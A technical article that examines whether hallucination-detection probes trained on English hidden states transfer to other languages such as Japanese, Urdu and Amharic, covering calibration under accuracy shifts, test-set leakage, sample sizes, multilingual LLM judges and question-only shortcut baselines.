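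If answers vary more in Urdu, the best threshold between high and low entropy will probably be higher for Urdu than for English, so "high" would mean different things in the two languages. Researchers could keep the English threshold for the transfer test, or avoid thresholds by measuring how well the probe's scores rank the questions by entropy. They should also group the answers in two ways, for example with LaBSE and with a multilingual entailment model, and have native speakers check a sample of the groups.

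A language's transfer scores don't mean much unless a probe trained and tested on that language beats chance. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) shows this with probes for grammatical agreement in 17 languages. Transfer accuracy was lower between less similar languages, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and distance over all 272 ordered pairs. But in four of the languages, the in-language probe did no better than chance. Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, and the share of variation that distance explained fell from 43% to 22%.

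The advantage found in English would extend to new languages if the English entropy probe predicted correctness in Urdu better than the English correctness probe did. If it predicted Urdu entropy well but correctness badly, the uncertainty signal would have transferred, and the likely problem would be that the model repeats the same wrong answers or that the correctness labels are faulty. If both English probes failed while both Urdu probes worked, the probe directions would differ between the languages, and training the English probe on entropy instead of correctness would not help. It would then make sense to compare the Urdu entropy probe with an Urdu correctness probe, since training the entropy probe requires Urdu questions but no answer key.

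## Whether a good transfer score means a usable detector

A probe trained on English can rank Japanese answers well and still be a poor detector, because AUROC ignores the size of the scores. Hiding unreliable answers requires a cut-off, and one chosen on English answers may let through far too many unreliable answers in Japanese. The test answers may also be easier to classify than the mistakes a model makes in real use.

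### Calibration when accuracy changes

Kyriakou and colleagues found that how well a probe's ranking transfers roughly follows linguistic distance, but in their analysis calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages.

Bayes' rule explains why accuracy matters. The odds that an answer is correct are the model's overall odds of being correct, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the hidden state. An ordinary probe trained on English learns the English overall odds as part of its constant b. If accuracy changes but correct and wrong answers otherwise get the same scores as before, the corrected odds are

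target odds = source odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

where π_S and π_T are the model's accuracy in the source and target languages.

Llama 3.1 8B answers 38% of MKQA questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese, so the correction multiplies the odds by 0.163/0.613, or about 0.27. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.27, or a probability of 0.21. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.71. The correction subtracts 1.33 from v·h + b, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A shift common to all hidden states needs the same kind of correction, so a single new constant can fix both problems.

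The example assumes a probe that is well calibrated in English. Kyriakou and colleagues do not train for calibration, because they weight correct answers so that both classes count equally. With full weighting, a score of 0.50 means that the hidden state gives no evidence for either class, so the probability that the answer is correct is the model's accuracy, 0.38 in English and 0.14 in Japanese.

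The weighting seems to have had less effect than this. The Japanese-trained probe has an ECE of 0.10 on Japanese, so its average score is at most 0.24. If the evidence were normally distributed, a fully weighted probe with the same AUROC would average about 0.40.

### When accuracy does not explain the calibration error

These are the ECE values for Llama on MKQA, with probes reading the last answer token.

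| Target language | Correct answers | In-language probe | English-trained probe | French-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38% | 0.13 | – | 0.16 |
| French | 27% | 0.11 | 0.23 | – |
| Polish | 26% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Spanish | 24% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Russian | 17% | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 14% | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

As expected, the English-trained probe does worst where accuracy is lowest. But its ECE is twice as high in Polish as in Spanish, even though accuracy is nearly the same in both. Differences in accuracy explain the French-trained probe's results even less well. Its worst result is in Spanish, where accuracy is only three points lower than in French, while in Russian it is as well calibrated as a Russian-trained probe. It still ranks Spanish answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, so a user who looked only at AUROC would miss the poor calibration.

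The change in accuracy alone can't explain the worst calibration error, which occurs in transfer from English to Japanese. Within each bin, the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers is at most their sum, so ECE can't exceed the overall average score plus the overall accuracy. For Japanese, ECE is 0.68 and accuracy is 0.14, so the average score must be at least 0.54.

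The average score in English can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it is at most 0.38 + 0.13 = 0.51. If only accuracy had changed, the average would be lower in Japanese, because Japanese has more wrong answers and wrong answers tend to get lower scores. The Japanese average is higher, so the scores must have shifted upwards.

Kyriakou and colleagues don't report average scores, so these limits are calculated from their rounded figures. Even allowing for rounding, the difference between 0.54 and 0.51 is at least about 0.01. The real shift is probably much larger. If the probe was overconfident in every bin, its average Japanese score was 0.82, and a change in accuracy alone would have produced an ECE of at most 0.37.

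The AUROC also fell from 0.78 in English to 0.64 in Japanese, and a change in accuracy would not cause that drop. The probe's scores for Japanese answers were evidently both too high and less informative.

Llama's results on MKQA also account for most of the relationship between accuracy and calibration among English-trained probes. Across the 20 tests at the last answer token (two models, two question sets and five target languages), the difference in accuracy correlates with ECE at about 0.58. Without the five Llama tests on MKQA, the correlation is only 0.08. Kyriakou and colleagues base their conclusion on all pairs of the six languages, averaged over models and question sets, so these 20 tests don't refute it. But accuracy is a poor guide to how well a particular probe will be calibrated.

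Accuracy can explain the differences in calibration only if it varies between the languages' test sets. The test sets must have kept the original differences in accuracy, although the paper says the evaluation samples were drawn so that the ratios of correct to wrong answers "match across all languages". A baseline that calls every answer wrong has an ECE equal to the model's accuracy. For Llama on MKQA, this baseline averages 0.24, the same as the model's average accuracy over the six languages.

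### The same AUROC with fewer correct answers

Even a probe that transfers perfectly can be less useful in a language where the model is usually wrong. On MKQA, Llama's in-language probes have similar AUROCs in English (0.78) and Japanese (0.80), but their PR-AUC, which here measures how well they pick out correct answers, is 0.67 in English and only 0.42 in Japanese.

Suppose a developer shows only answers that score above a cut-off, and wants 80% of them to be correct. If scores for correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, the English filter can show about 25% of the correct answers. The Japanese filter can show only about 4%, because wrong answers are so common in Japanese that the cut-off has to be very high. Warning users about wrong answers is easier in Japanese because there are more of them.

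### Translated answers with English labels

*MultiHaluDet* reports some of the highest scores in languages other than English. Its detector combines statistics of the hidden states from 32 layers, such as their size and spread, with statistics of the next-token scores, and passes them through a transformer network and six further classifiers. The models are Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and the datasets are HaluEval and an adapted version of TriviaQA.

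| Language | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Bangla | 0.88–0.89 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Amharic | 0.76–0.79 | 0.73–0.76 |

The test uses translated answers with English labels, so it contains none of the mistakes that Mistral or Llama would make when answering in Amharic. For the question about the capital of Irion County, a test set like this would pair the Hindi question with a translation of "Mertzon" and with some wrong answer taken from English. The detector would never be tested on "Albemarle", the answer the Llama model gave in Hindi.

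The results of simpler methods also suggest that this is a different task. The average probability of an answer's tokens had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.49 on the English data. In Kyriakou and colleagues' tests, sequence likelihood, a similar measure, scored 0.72 to 0.80 on answers the models had generated themselves in English. The models and questions differ, but one plausible reason for the gap is that token probabilities give little information about an answer the model didn't write.

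The correct answers in the TriviaQA set are reference answers, while the wrong ones come from Gemma-2-2B. If the two groups differ in length or wording, the detector could partly learn where an answer came from instead of whether it is true. A text classifier given only the answers would show how much this matters, but the team did not test one.

Translation can also introduce errors. The researchers translated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 100 items per language from each dataset, and found that 96% of those translations were accurate. Three authors who are native speakers checked the Bangla items. For French and Amharic, the team translated the items back into English, which can miss unnatural wording if the meaning is right. They don't give the size of the test set.

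In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) translated an English hallucination dataset into 30 languages for training and describe the result as noisy. For a separate evaluation set, they had GPT-4 insert hallucinations into answers. Inserted errors are useful for testing a detector in many languages, but they differ from a model's own mistakes.

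### Translations on both sides of the split

*MultiHaluDet* uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests each part with a detector trained on the other four. The paper doesn't state which languages the detector was trained on, or whether all translations of a question were kept in the same part.

If the probe was trained on English and each language was split 80/20 separately at random, about 80% of the French test items would have an English version in the training data. If all four languages were pooled before the split, about 99% of test items would have at least one translation in the training data (1 − 0.2³). Each translation kept its source item's label, so the labels would match too.

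One of the paper's examples shows how easy such items could be. The question asks which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. The correct answer is "Mahogany" and the wrong one is "Love Story". The French version uses the same titles, and the Bangla and Amharic versions add the English titles in brackets. A detector that had seen the English pair in training could recognise the wrong answer without detecting any sign of hallucination. Since the splitting method is unknown, these scores are weak evidence of zero-shot transfer.

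Kyriakou and colleagues say they split their parallel data to prevent leakage, but they describe only keeping the proportions of correct and wrong answers the same and don't mention keeping translations of a question together. If they split each language separately, about 70% of the target-language test questions would have a version in the source-language training set. This leakage would help less than in *MultiHaluDet*, because a model can answer a question correctly in English and wrongly in Japanese. But it would help only the transferred probe, so it would make the transfer gap look smaller than it is.

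### How many answers a test needs

A common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC A, with m correct and n wrong answers, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.85 measured on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.039, so the 95% interval is about ±0.08. A difference between 0.85 and 0.80 would be well within the noise.

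A random sample of 100 Japanese answers from Llama would include only about 14 correct ones. The interval would be ±0.13, and the developer would need about 280 answers to get back to ±0.08. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the ranking test would need fewer answers for the same precision, but the sample would no longer reflect the model's real accuracy, which the developer needs for calibration.

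### Judges that make different mistakes in different languages

Most researchers can't read every language they study, so they often use language models to label answers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges on parallel data in 25 languages. All the answers they judged were reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one.

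The judges' consistency between languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges were less consistent in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

Kappa makes the problem look worse than it is here, because it can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. Those figures imply that any two languages got the same verdict about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had a higher kappa, 0.37, but its verdicts agreed only about 91% of the time. On maths questions they agreed about 80% of the time, which would matter a lot when training or testing a probe. Because every answer was correct, the experiment can't show whether judges accept wrong answers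 more often in some languages.

The judges in *Shared Doubt* accepted 8 of the 13 correct Japanese answers (62%), a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%. If the true rate is 62%, Llama's actual accuracy on Japanese questions would be closer to 20% than to 14%, which would change both the correction for accuracy and the AUROC.

On Global-MMLU, the team also used different judges for different languages, with GPT-4.1 for French and, to save money, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for the other five. The two judges agreed on 94% of Llama's French answers, but the team doesn't report an agreement rate for the other languages.

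*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that use LLM judges, some of which don't report checking the judges' reliability in the languages concerned. In one study, models and humans agreed fairly well when comparing two answers, but less well when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. Checking a few dozen English labels therefore provides little evidence about the quality of labels in Bengali.

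### Shortcuts that survive translation

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many detectors owe part of their success to the question and not to anything the model knows. They describe three main shortcuts:

- Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong, and the detector learns to distrust that kind of question.
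- A model may be better at one subject than another, so a detector can score well by recognising the subject.
- A question with two options is easier to answer by guessing than an open one, so the form of the question also predicts correctness.

All three can remain after translation, so a detector that relies on them can transfer well without picking up any sign of uncertainty that the hidden states share across languages.

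To measure this, Seo and colleagues subtract the score of a predictor that uses only information about the question from that of the full detector:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ full score − question-only score

The difference is only approximate, because the two kinds of information overlap. If a model knows little about history, the subject of the question and the model's uncertainty both predict a wrong answer, and the subtraction counts the shared information as coming from the question. A small difference means that the detector adds little to what anyone could predict from the question, but it doesn't prove that the hidden state contains no sign of uncertainty.

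The right baseline depends on the test set. In *MultiHaluDet*'s TriviaQA data, every question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a baseline needs the text of the answer as well as the question to distinguish the two. For Kyriakou and colleagues' probes at the last query token, a classifier given only the question would be a fair comparison.

### Checks before using a transferred probe

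A developer who wants to use an English probe in Japanese should first have native speakers label a random sample of the model's answers to real Japanese users as correct or incorrect. With 280 answers, the estimate of Llama's accuracy would be about 14% ± 4 points. The correction would then turn a score of 0.50 from an ordinary probe calibrated in English into something between 0.15 and 0.26. This is imprecise, but much better than treating the score as an even chance that the answer is correct.

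The sample can also correct a shift in the scores. The simplest method keeps the probe's direction and fits only two new numbers, a and c:

p = sigmoid(a(v·h + b) + c)

Kyriakou and colleagues suggest temperature scaling or isotonic regression for recalibration but don't test either. Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in accuracy because it fits *a* and leaves *c* at zero, so a score of 0.50 would stay at 0.50. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, so it can correct for that change, but it usually needs more labels. None of these methods can repair a bad ranking. If AUROC on the sample is close to 0.5, the developer needs a different probe or a measure such as sequence likelihood.

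The cut-off should come from the same Japanese sample and reflect how harmful mistakes would be. A medical service might accept only answers that are very likely to be correct, while a search tool might just mark the least reliable ones. The developer should choose the cut-off on one part of the sample and test it on the rest, because a cut-off tuned and tested on the same few correct answers will look better than it is. If the Japanese questions are translations of the English training questions, all versions of each question must also stay on the same side of the split.

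Finally, the developer should train a multilingual text classifier on the same English questions, answers and labels, without the hidden states, and test it on the same Japanese answers. Resampling the questions many times and recalculating both AUROCs each time would show whether the probe's lead is larger than sampling noise. If the probe has no clear lead, the text classifier is the better choice, because it also works with models whose hidden states the developer can't access.
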